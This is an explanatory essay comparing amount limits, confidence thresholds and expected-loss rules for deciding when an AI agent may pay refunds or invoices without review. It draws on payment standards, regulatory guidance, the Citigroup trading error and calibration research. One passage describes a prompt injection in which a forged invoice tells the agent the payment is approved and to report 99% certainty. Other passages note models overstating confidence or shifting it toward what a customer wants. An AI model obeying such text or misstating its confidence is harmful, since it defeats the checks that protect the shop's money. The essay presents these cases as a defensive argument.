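# Setting an AI agent's permissions by the money at stake, by its confidence, or by both

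## What it means to limit what an AI agent may do alone

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order, sending an e-mail or moving money, and other programs, called tools, carry them out. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which actions it may take alone and which need someone's approval first. Employers make the same decision about their staff, often by limiting how much money an employee may commit without approval. An agent's permissions could also depend on its confidence, because a language model can give a numerical estimate of how likely each action is to be right.

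An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can issue refunds and pay suppliers. Suppose the agent receives three requests. A regular customer wants $40 back for a broken lamp. Someone whose account is two days old wants $400 back for a parcel they say never arrived. A supplier's $5,000 invoice is due. In each case the agent can act, refuse or escalate, which means passing the proposed action to a reviewer instead of carrying it out. The reviewer may be a person, a committee or a second system.

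| Request | If the agent acts and is wrong | If the agent refuses and is wrong | If the agent escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund, regular customer | The shop loses $40 | The customer loses $40, and the shop may lose the customer | A reviewer spends time on a $40 question |
| $400 refund, new account | The shop loses $400, probably for good if this was fraud | An honest new customer loses $400 | The customer waits; the reviewer may or may not spot a fraud |
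| $5,000 supplier invoice | The shop loses up to $5,000 if the invoice is a forgery | The supplier goes unpaid and may charge a late fee | The payment may miss its date |

The agent bears none of these losses. Escalating has drawbacks too, and the reviewer can also make the wrong decision. The refusal column is easy to overlook because an agent that may turn people down on its own can do harm without transferring any money, and a limit on payments won't prevent that harm.

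Companies can already buy agents like this. In *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, gives the example of an agent that looks up an order, processes a refund and updates the customer's record without human involvement. (The protocol is a standard way of connecting agents to tools.) A year later AWS also offered a more restrictive arrangement, which 최 (2026) described in *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원* for the Korean news site inews24. The agent can start a refund by supplying the order number and the reason, but the company's own workflow then runs the eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payout in a fixed order, and the agent cannot skip or rearrange these steps. A limit in the surrounding software holds whatever the model outputs, whereas a limit that exists only as an instruction to the model holds only as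 far as the model follows it.

### Permission is separate from ability

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's freedom to act as a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a simple one can run unattended all day on a narrow job. They define five levels by the role left to the user:

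- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares both planning and work with the agent and can take over at any point.
- A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs credentials or is about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the logs and press an off-switch.

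An agent that works alone up to some limit and escalates beyond it belongs at the approver level, but the scheme treats the user as whoever makes the request. In the shop, the customer requests the money, and a member of staff responsible for protecting it approves the request.

Feng and colleagues leave two problems open at this level. Approvers who have stopped paying attention may approve requests without checking them, which defeats the purpose of asking. An agent told to ask before consequential actions also needs a reliable way to identify them. A permission rule settles the second problem in advance by specifying an observable feature that marks an action for escalation.

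### Four things a rule could look at

The simplest option is to base the limit on the amount of money named in the request. Much of the appeal is that ordinary software can read this amount from the payment instruction without using the model.

The stakes of an action are the loss that would follow if it turned out to be wrong, measured in money where possible. They often differ from the amount of the transaction. If the $5,000 invoice is genuine but the shop has already paid it, the supplier will probably credit the second payment, and the only loss will be some paperwork. A change to the supplier's bank details moves no money but could divert every later payment to a thief. Agents do change records of this general kind. Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents, reported that agent actions such as updating delivery addresses and starting returns rose 70% in the 2025 Cyber Week over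 the week before. The stakes also depend heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that two runs with the same risk of failure can differ greatly in how much they need someone to step in, because opening the wrong file is easy to reverse and sending an e-mail to the wrong recipient may not be.

Self-reported confidence is a model's stated probability that its own answer or action is right. Track record is the error rate measured on past actions of the same kind, regardless of the model's reported confidence. If the shop audits 1,000 past refunds under $50 and finds 12 mistakes, the track record for those refunds is a 1.2% error rate.

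An agent's track record and its self-reported confidence are both signs of its reliability, but they fail in different ways. A track record gives the same figure for every refund in the class, so it cannot identify an unusual one. It also requires somebody to find out which refunds were mistakes, and nobody may bother for $40. It becomes outdated when the shop changes the model or fraudsters change their methods. Self-reported confidence varies from case to case and is available on the first day, but it comes from the system whose judgement is in doubt. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that such reports can shift towards what the other party seems to prefer, which matters when that party is a customer requesting a $400 refund.

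### Where a confidence figure comes from

The cheapest way to estimate an agent's confidence is to ask it to add a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure" to each proposed action. This works with any model and adds almost nothing to the running cost, but the answer depends on how the question is worded, and Lin and colleagues describe a common tendency towards high, round numbers.

Other methods use the probabilities that a language model computes for each word it might output next. A developer can read off how probable the model's chosen output was, or show the model a question with its proposed answer and take the probability it assigns to the word "True". A known flaw of the first method is that several wordings can express one decision, so the probability may be split between "issue the refund" and "approve the refund" even when the model's output leaves no real doubt about what to do.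 Both methods also require access to the probabilities. Without it, a developer can run the model ten times and count how often it proposes the same action, but this is a rough substitute and costs ten times as much. It can also be hard to decide which actions count as the same, since different database queries can return the same result, and a repeated query can return a different result once the data have changed.

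The remaining option is a separate predictor, usually a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and estimates whether the output is correct. It takes little enough compute to run at every step but needs access to the model's internals, which users of a closed commercial model do not have. Lin and colleagues found no study testing whether predictors trained on factual questions also work for judging actions in long tasks with tools. Strictly, only the stated figure is self-reported. A predictor that a shop trains on the outcomes of its past refunds already incorporates some track record.

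### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. A score is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often actions succeed, so nine in ten of the actions given 90% succeed. Discrimination is how well the score separates actions that will succeed from those that will fail. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen successful action has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score gets 50% on this measure.

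Suppose the agent handles ten refunds and gets two wrong. Here is how three imaginary scores, each assigned before anyone knew the outcome, would do.

| Score | What it gave | Calibrated? | Expected calibration error | Right outranks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% to all ten | Yes | 0 | 50% |
| B | 99% to the eight right ones, 95% to the two wrong ones | No | 0.198 | 100% |
| C | 100% to five, all right; 60% to five, three of them right | Yes | 0 | 81% |

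Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and observed success rate, with each group of cases weighted by its size. For score B that is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.198.

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to escalate, because any confidence threshold (the probability of being right above which the agent may act alone) would let all ten refunds through or stop all ten. Score B ranks the refunds perfectly, so a threshold of 97% would stop only the two wrong ones. But a shop that treated Score B's figures as true probabilities and let the agent act alone above 90% would pay out both wrong refunds.

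Past outcomes can repair score B. Once the shop has seen enough cases to learn that "95%" in practice means "wrong", it can relabel the scores. No relabelling helps score A, because every case carries the same number and will still carry the same number afterwards. This is why a low calibration error on its own should impress nobody. An agent that is right 99% of the time can achieve one by answering "99%" to everything. (Ten cases are of course far too few to judge a real score, and with real data the measured error also shifts with how the analyst groups the cases.)

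Agents rarely do anything in one step, which adds a further complication. Say a refund involves finding the right order and then paying the right sum, and the agent is correct 90% of the time on each. If the errors are independent, the whole refund is right 81% of the time. If both errors always stem from one cause, such as opening the wrong customer's account, the figure is 90%, and if they never coincide it is 80%. The range widens with weaker steps. Lin and colleagues give a case of two steps at 50% each, where the whole task succeeds half the time or never, depending on whether the errors coincide. Good confidence figures for the individual steps therefore don't guarantee a good figure for the whole refund, so a shop has to test the agent's confidence against finished refunds.

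### How much agents already do with money and records

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and found that 67% served software and IT tasks. Over that period, though, action tools, which change something in the outside world rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of tool packages able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Finance was the outlier among high-stakes occupations, with more action tools than the pattern across other occupations would predict. These counts are better evidence of what agents could do than of what they did, since a download records an installation, not a payment, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect developers trying things out.

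For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and customer service and finance for no more than a few percent each. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. 73% of calls seemed to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. These figures are estimates because Claude classified each call in isolation, and the share with a human in the loop could be higher if customers review actions later in their own systems.

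In the same work, people loosened permissions as they gained experience. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve every action by hand unless they change the setting. Newcomers approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This resembles granting permissions based on a track record, but the users were relying on impressions formed over hundreds of sessions rather than a calculated error rate.

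Retailers are ahead of shoppers in using AI agents. AWS extended its customer-service line again on 30 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). On 27 November, Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

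### Three positions

In the shop example, the agent might put its chance of being right at 80% for the $40 refund, 98% for the $400 refund and 99% for the invoice. It is least sure about the $40 refund because the customer's account of the damage is muddled.

Suppose an agent is 80% confident that a $40 refund is correct, 98% confident in a $400 refund, and 99% confident in a $5,000 invoice, and that these figures are accurate. Some people would limit the agent by the money at stake, as spending limits in agent payment systems do, because a ceiling limits the damage even if the model misjudges its own reliability. With a limit of $100, the agent pays the $40 refund and escalates the other two payments. Others would limit it by how likely it is to be right, based on its confidence or track record, because the size of a payment is a poor guide to whether it is a mistake. With a confidence threshold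 of 95%, the agent pays the $400 refund and the invoice and escalates the $40 refund. A third group would combine the two and have the agent escalate only when the expected loss, the probability of error multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the cost of review. If a review costs $10 and a mistake loses the full sum, the agent pays both refunds, which have an expected loss of $8 each, and escalates the invoice, which has an expected loss of $50.

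## The case for limits set by the amount at stake

An agent's error rate is hard for the shop to measure, but software can read the size of a payment without relying on the model. A $100 limit therefore applies in the same way whether the agent is right, confused or acting on text that a fraudster wrote.

A confidence threshold offers less protection against the fraudster than an amount limit does. Suppose a forged invoice contains hidden text telling the agent that the finance director has approved the payment and that it should report 99% certainty. This is prompt injection, an attack in which instructions planted in material the agent reads change what it does. The proposed payment and the confidence figure both come from the model that read the invoice, so one successful injection corrupts both. The amount limit runs in separate software, so if it is set at $100, the most the fraudster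 can do is ask for $99. A model might also overstate its certainty without an attack, for instance if its training rewarded finishing tasks without interruption, but this would not get a $5,000 payment past the $100 limit.

Some security researchers reason the same way. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, argues that model-level guardrails will prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy, and that the surrounding system has to supply the defence. This is a forecast, and it supports any check outside the model, including a list of approved payees. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for agents that trade and pay, defines four levels of financial autonomy. At the second-lowest, the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. The review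 places the new kinds of security risk at the two levels above it.

### Reasoning from the worst case

The expected loss on a payment is p × L, where p is the probability of error and L is the loss if an error occurs. The shop knows L roughly, because a wrong payment usually loses no more than the sum paid. If the shop knows nothing about p, the expected loss could be as high as L, and the shop can reduce that maximum only by reducing L.

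Suppose the shop believes that its agent is wrong on 1% of $5,000 invoices, for an expected loss of $50 on each. If the true rate is 20%, the expected loss is $1,000. If a forger has learned how to fool the agent, the error rate on the forger's invoices is close to 100%, and the shop loses nearly $5,000 per invoice on average. With a $100 limit, the agent can lose at most $100 on a single payment in all of these cases.

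Error rates are also least certain for the largest payments, because there are few of them. A shop that pays three large invoices a month has only 36 outcomes after a year. Even if the agent handled all 36 correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 8%, since an agent with that rate would get all 36 right about one time in twenty. At 8%, the expected loss on a $5,000 invoice is $400.

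A limit on each payment can still allow a large total loss. If the agent makes 300 refunds a day and every one is wrong, a $100 limit allows a loss of $30,000 a day. Supporters of amount limits therefore usually add a cumulative limit on the total over a period. A cumulative limit of $2,000 a day caps the daily loss at $2,000. With a single-payment limit K and a cumulative limit B, the loss from N payments in one period is at most N × K or B, whichever is smaller.

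A weakness of this argument is that it gives the shop no way to choose the limit. If a review costs $10 and the shop assumes the worst about p, it should escalate every payment above $10. If it sets the limit at $100 instead, it is assuming that fewer than one in ten payments near the limit are wrong, since 10% of $100 is the cost of a review. The limit therefore still depends on a belief about the error rate. In practice, the owner of the money can pick a sum it could afford to lose, much as people choose the excess on an insurance policy.

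### How a signed spending limit works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases made by agents. Work on the standard has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Much like the argument above, the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* reasons that trust in a payment can't rest only on interpreting a language model's probabilistic output.

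Suppose a user wants a pair of shoes for no more than $200 and will be away when the agent buys them. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts a "payment mandate", a digital document that lists the conditions a payment must meet, and a matching mandate for the goods.
2. The user reads and approves both on a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved. The signed mandates include the agent's own cryptographic key, which ties the permission to that agent, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
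3. The agent shops. When it finds the shoes, the merchant sends a signed checkout, and the agent signs a second payment mandate with the exact payee and amount.
4. The agent sends both payment mandates to the company that supplies the user's payment details, called the credential provider, and to the card network if there is one. Deterministic code there compares the payment with every condition the user approved.
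5. If everything matches, the credential provider releases what the agent needs to pay. If anything fails, it returns an error.

In the worked example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the agent may spend up to $200 at a single merchant, and the mandate expires one hour after it is created. The agent proposes a payment of $199, which is within the limit. A payment of $201 would fail however certain the agent was. The protocol does not automatically send the failed payment to a reviewer, so the agent would have to ask the user for a new approval.

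AP2 defines eight kinds of condition for payments, including an allowed range for the amount of each payment, a total budget, a list of permitted payees and a rule on how often the agent may pay. None of the eight refers to the agent's confidence. To enforce the budget, the verifier keeps a running total and rejects any payment that would take the total over the maximum.

The first step is a weak point because the agent drafts the limits that are supposed to contain it. AP2's designers treat any agent as a potential attacker, so they keep language models out of the approval screen, but a user who approves without reading could still sign a $2,000 limit for a $200 errand. There is also little experience to judge the design by. Mao and colleagues described AP2 in early 2026 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation, so it shows how a limit can work but not yet how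 much money a limit saves.

### Limits in national systems and official guidance

India's version relies on setting money aside in advance. On its instant payment network, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a feature called UPI Circle lets an account holder allow somebody else to start payments under rules the holder sets. The network's operator, the National Payments Corporation of India, extended the feature to software in October 2025, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co's briefing *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025). A second feature, Reserve Pay, lets a customer block a sum for several later payments. Apetrei (2026) reported in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* that banks cap the blocked sum at about $105 for up to 90 days, and that a planned Unified Agent Protocol would build on both features, possibly with a different cap.

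The average UPI payment was about $13 in August 2026, based on monthly totals in Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Allow AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, so the present cap covers roughly eight payments of that size. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that NPCI still put the protocol on hold in September while it worked on safeguards, including the question of liability when an agent goes rogue. A low cap limits the loss but does not settle who pays for it. Forkast reported that the payments company Pine Labs already had a protocol for agents running on UPI from June 2026.

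The card networks leave the size of the limit to the user but require somebody to enforce it. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, says that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction and apply controls that match what the user delegated. Goodwin advises these companies to specify amount thresholds and to stop for confirmation when an amount is unusual. American users have a legal reason to want a low limit. If a consumer gives an agent the credentials for a bank account, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorised, even those the consumer never intended. The consumer may therefore have no claim on the bank, and a limit set beforehand may be the only protection against a large loss.

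Official guidance also uses amounts as triggers for approval. In May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which gives a payment above a predefined amount as an example of a step that needs human approval. IMDA also prefers limits built into the software to instructions in a prompt. The amount is just one of several triggers. In the first version, from January, IMDA suggested approval for high-stakes, irreversible and atypical actions. It listed making payments as irreversible without setting a minimum sum, and included approval above a certain amount as an option that users could set for themselves.

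The May version also describes a company that limits its agent by stakes, although the agent's tasks have no dollar amount attached. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation firm, uses the agent for internal IT requests. Before launch, staff scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The agent records a confidence score for each action it takes alone, but the score is used only in a reviewer's biweekly audit and doesn't affect the agent's permissions. The case study reports an annual saving of $121,000 in licence fees but no error rate, so it can't show whether each type of request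 is in the right tier.

### Citigroup's trading error of May 2022

The most detailed evidence on hard limits comes from a human error. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order system had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box, and at about $7,684 a unit, the order came to $444 billion.

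The trader did check the order. But an external data feed was down, so the system filled in −1 for the missing price. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two British regulators that fined the bank. If asked at that moment, the trader would probably have reported high confidence.

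The system had two kinds of limit. A hard block cancelled an order and the trader could not override it, while a soft block only produced a warning. The order set off 711 messages in a single pop-up window that displayed 18 at a time. Sixty-five of the messages were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large financial firms. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

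| What happened | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system cancelled | $248 billion |
| The trader overrode warnings and sent on | $196 billion |
| The trading system did not accept | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during the selling | $163 billion |
| The bank sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

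The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after sending it. The sale cost the bank $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

The hard blocks stopped 56% of the value and the warnings stopped none of it. This is only one incident, but the comparison is unusually direct because the same person faced both kinds of limit on the same order. The hard blocks let the rest through because they applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, and 291 of the 349 orders fell below both thresholds. The only limit on the whole basket was a soft one at $100 million, which triggered but showed no total because the data feed was down. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that the same block in London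 would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added one there eleven days after the error and cut the limit per stock to $250 million.

Even the new limit catches only enormous mistakes. At $4 billion, it is 69 times the order the trader meant to place, so an order for $580 million, with one zero too many, would have stayed below it. Thresholds can also be loosened and then left unreviewed. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. The bank raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review the new figure until after the error.

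### Large routine payments and small wrong ones

Critics object that amount limits stop the wrong payments. In the shop, a $100 limit holds up the supplier's invoice, which is the payment most likely to be right, but lets through the lamp refund, which is the one most likely to be wrong.

A supporter can answer that the shop can afford both errors. An unnecessary review of the invoice costs $10 and may cause some delay, and a wrong refund costs $40. A forged $5,000 invoice would cost as much as 125 wrong lamp refunds. The limit is meant to prevent a loss the shop could not easily absorb, and it can do so even if it sorts ordinary payments badly.

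Large routine payments can also have their own limit. The shop could let the agent pay one named supplier up to $5,500 a month, and AP2's conditions on payee, amount and frequency can express such a rule. Software can check the rule without consulting the model. A limit can also depend on what is normal. Citigroup had a hard block on any order above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, and after its error it extended that block to the London desk's algorithmic orders. The FCA found that this block, too, would have cancelled every order in the basket. These refinements help with payments somebody has foreseen, but a new supplier's first invoice still has to wait for approval.

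Limits set by the amount at stake protect less well against small mistakes. A cumulative limit caps the total, but once the agent reaches it, honest customers have to wait as well, and this is most likely on the busiest days. Small, steady losses may never trigger it. If the agent pays 40 refunds a day averaging $40, it spends $1,600, which is below a daily ceiling of $2,000. If 5% of those refunds are wrong, the shop loses $80 a day, or about $29,000 a year, without reaching either limit. It would find out only by auditing past refunds.

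A purchase can also meet every limit and still be useless. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight that matches all the traveller's instructions but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The fare is within budget, so a price limit would not catch the mistake. A missed connection could also cost more than the fare, in which case the price understates the stakes. A rule based only on amounts can also fail when an agent splits one payment into several smaller ones or acts on something that has no price.

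The worst-case argument therefore still holds despite the objection, provided the limit covers the right total and nobody can click past it. But a limit on the amount doesn't help the shop tell a good $40 refund from a bad one, and if most of the shop's payments are small, most of its mistakes may be small too.

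## The case for limits set by confidence or track record

An amount limit treats all $40 refunds alike, but an agent makes more mistakes on some than on others. Suppose one customer wants a refund for a broken lamp. Another wants to exchange the lamp if the blue one is in stock, and otherwise wants the money back on a different card. Both requests involve $40, but the agent is more likely to get the exchange wrong. If the shop can tell in advance which requests the agent is more likely to get wrong, it can have someone review those and let the agent handle the rest alone. By the same reasoning, the agent can pay a routine $5,000 invoice without review.

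In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) tested whether software can recognise the difficult requests. They used τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policies. Their router switches a conversation to a stricter workflow when it detects signs such as fallback instructions, changes of mind or updates that must happen in a certain order. The stricter workflow checks each change to the company's records before making it. In the main retail set-up, the router switched only conversations that the researchers had marked as conflicted. The stricter workflow made agents more reliable on the marked tasks in all three retail set-ups, though results across all tasks were mixed. The checks were automatic, so the experiment doesn't show how well a human reviewer would handle the same requests.

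An agent's past failures also help predict whether it will fail again. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, used the same benchmark to test a predictor based only on how often the agent failed in its other attempts at the task. Its median discrimination between failed and successful runs was 85.5% across 18 combinations of model, agent set-up and type of service. A shop rarely gets an identical request several times, but broad categories may be enough. On another benchmark, a predictor using only subject and difficulty labels reached 82.6%, though the benchmark's designers had supplied those labels and a shop would have to devise its own.

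### The risk-coverage trade-off

A confidence threshold determines both coverage, the share of cases the agent handles alone, and risk, the error rate on those cases. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trade-off between them to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to classify.

Suppose the shop's agent gets 50 of 1,000 refund requests wrong, and the shop ranks the requests by the agent's confidence. The numbers below are made up, but the pattern is typical of a useful confidence score.

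| Agent handles alone | Requests escalated | Errors among those it handles | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 24 of 900 | 2.7% |
| 80% | 200 | 14 of 800 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 of 500 | 1.0% |

Escalating the 100 least certain requests sends a reviewer 26 errors. A random 100 would contain about five, as would the 100 largest refunds if refund size were unrelated to error. At $10 a review, the shop pays $38 per error sent to a reviewer when it selects requests by confidence, and $200 when it selects them by amount. The advantage shrinks quickly, because the next 100 least certain requests contain ten errors and the 300 after that contain only nine.

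In practice, accuracy rises less steeply with confidence. *READY or Not* (2026), by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 medical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys had failed after a scan, and stated its confidence. Half of the cases were used to set the thresholds. On these, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Counting only the half of these cases where each was most confident, accuracy was 79.2% for GPT-5.4 and 83.7% for Sonnet 5.

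That difference affects how much review each system needs. The researchers set a target of 76% reliability for agent and reviewer together, and required statistical evidence from the other half of the cases that each system met it. GPT-5.4 had to escalate 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, so GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review even though the two agents were nearly equally accurate. Nobody reviewed the escalated cases, so the calculation assumes that reviewers get 90% of them right. Sonnet 5 would still have qualified with reviewers who were right 68% of the time.

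These results support using confidence to rank cases, but not to decide when an agent can spend money without review. Sonnet 5 was wrong about one time in six even on the half of cases where it was most confident, which would be far too high an error rate for refunds. The method can also fail because of how a model states its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and on the first half of the data, no threshold met the target except one that sent every case to review.

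The right threshold depends on how many errors a higher one would prevent, and a high threshold can escalate decisions needlessly. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system that escalates decisions when its confidence is low. With a threshold of 50%, it made 69% of decisions alone, and 250 of those 251 were valid. Raising the threshold to 95% cut the share to 44%, although there had been only one invalid decision to prevent. The confidence figures were useful for ranking decisions, but they were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points as probabilities.

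### Improving on the model's first answer

A shop can get a better confidence figure just by asking for it at the last step of a task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues had five open models research difficult questions, mostly on the web, and state their confidence at every step. Stated confidence had a discrimination of 85% at the last step. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities exceeded 60%.

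The researchers attribute this to agents changing direction. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% once the agent combined the clues and found the right man. The low figures applied to searches it later abandoned. A shop should therefore ask the agent for its confidence just before the payment, once it has looked up the order and the refund policy. This is too late if the agent has already changed a record.

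Asking the same model to check its answer can also help. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared this self-checking with using the average probability of the words in a small model's answer as a confidence score. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with the model answering only the 80% it was surest of, self-checking cut the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. On another set, self-checking cut it only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and adding up the logarithms of the word probabilities instead of averaging them did better, at 37.5%. A shop would have to test such a method on its own refunds.

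Developers can also train a model directly for the trade-off between how many questions it answers and how often its answers are wrong. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for reducing the area under its risk-coverage curve. They report a better trade-off than with several methods that train for accuracy or calibration.

### Predicting success from the whole course of a task

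Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, leave the agent as it is and train a separate predictor to read its work. They are researchers at Salesforce, which sells agents of this kind. The predictor never asks the agent how sure it is. Its input is the probability the model gave to each word it wrote, at every step of the task. From these the researchers compute 48 numbers in four groups:

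- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much it fluctuates within a step
- how confident the model was at the first and last steps
- how long the task took, in steps and words

A logistic regression then turns the 48 numbers, x, into a probability of success, σ(w·x + b), where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The regression is trained on past tasks that another language model labelled as successes or failures. On a sample, those labels agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. The researchers chose a simple predictor because recorded tasks are expensive to collect. With 100 to 400 examples, more complex networks performed worse and less consistently.

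The tests covered eight sets of questions and tasks. The table covers three of those sets and compares the agent's stated confidence with the better of two versions of the predictor.

| Test | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, predictor | Discrimination, stated | Discrimination, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 65.5% | 75.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 59.3% | 70.6% |
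| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 61.4% | 64.4% |

The calibration gains are less useful than they look for deciding which answers to escalate. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell by 95%, but discrimination rose by only three points. The predictor had probably learned that the agent usually fails on that test, which corrects its overconfidence but does little to show which answers to escalate. The ten-point gains in discrimination on the other two tests are more useful to a shop.

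A predictor trained on one kind of task can also mislead on another. When the researchers trained one on multiple-choice exam questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, its discrimination matched that of a predictor trained on that exam, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.504 instead of 0.031. A version trained on seven of the tests was better calibrated on the eighth, GAIA, which involves planning and using tools, than a predictor trained on GAIA itself (an error of 0.118 against 0.142), though its discrimination was lower (64.7% against 68.6%). A shop could therefore start with a general predictor, but it would need its own refund outcomes before it could trust a figure such as 95%, especially since none of the eight tests involved payments.

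### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trains the agent itself to estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed. At each step, the agent reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then outputs an action and its estimate, a number from 0 to 100. Hathidara scores each estimate against how the task ended, whereas earlier methods had mostly trained confidence against whether the current answer or step was right.

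The reward for a stated confidence c is 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. Exaggerating therefore lowers the average reward: an agent with a 70% chance of success gets 0.79 on average if it states 70% and 0.70 if it states 100%. In live training, the agent tries each task six times, and the method strengthens the behaviour in attempts that scored above the group's average, both for succeeding and for accurate confidence.

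The main experiments used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two text-based game worlds and a simulated shopping site called WebShop. Training on recorded attempts raised discrimination from 46% to 85% on WebShop and from just above 50% to 68% and 72% in the games. Much of that gain can be explained by how far along the task was and how much the agent had written. A predictor based only on those two measures scored 79% and 86% in the games, better than the trained confidence. It scored 80% on WebShop, below the trained confidence, so the agent had learned something more there.

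Live training in ALFWorld, one of the game worlds, was a fairer test. Over the first three steps, when position in the task reveals little about whether the agent will succeed, discrimination rose from 69% to between 74% and 79%, depending on the version of the reward. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Hathidara notes that much of this fall came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Training for confidence did not make the agent worse at the tasks, and it still completed about one in five.

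The agent had learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but in ALFWorld, training made it no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. This matters little in the shop, where each request gets one attempt and the aim is to find the difficult requests. But the untrained agent was already good at this after a few steps. If a controller kept only the half of tasks with the highest early confidence, about 36% of them succeeded before training and 35–36% after it. Training did improve discrimination at the first step, from 56% to between 64% and 70%. This earlier warning would help a shop most where the agent's first actions are hard to undo.

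### Permissions that follow a track record

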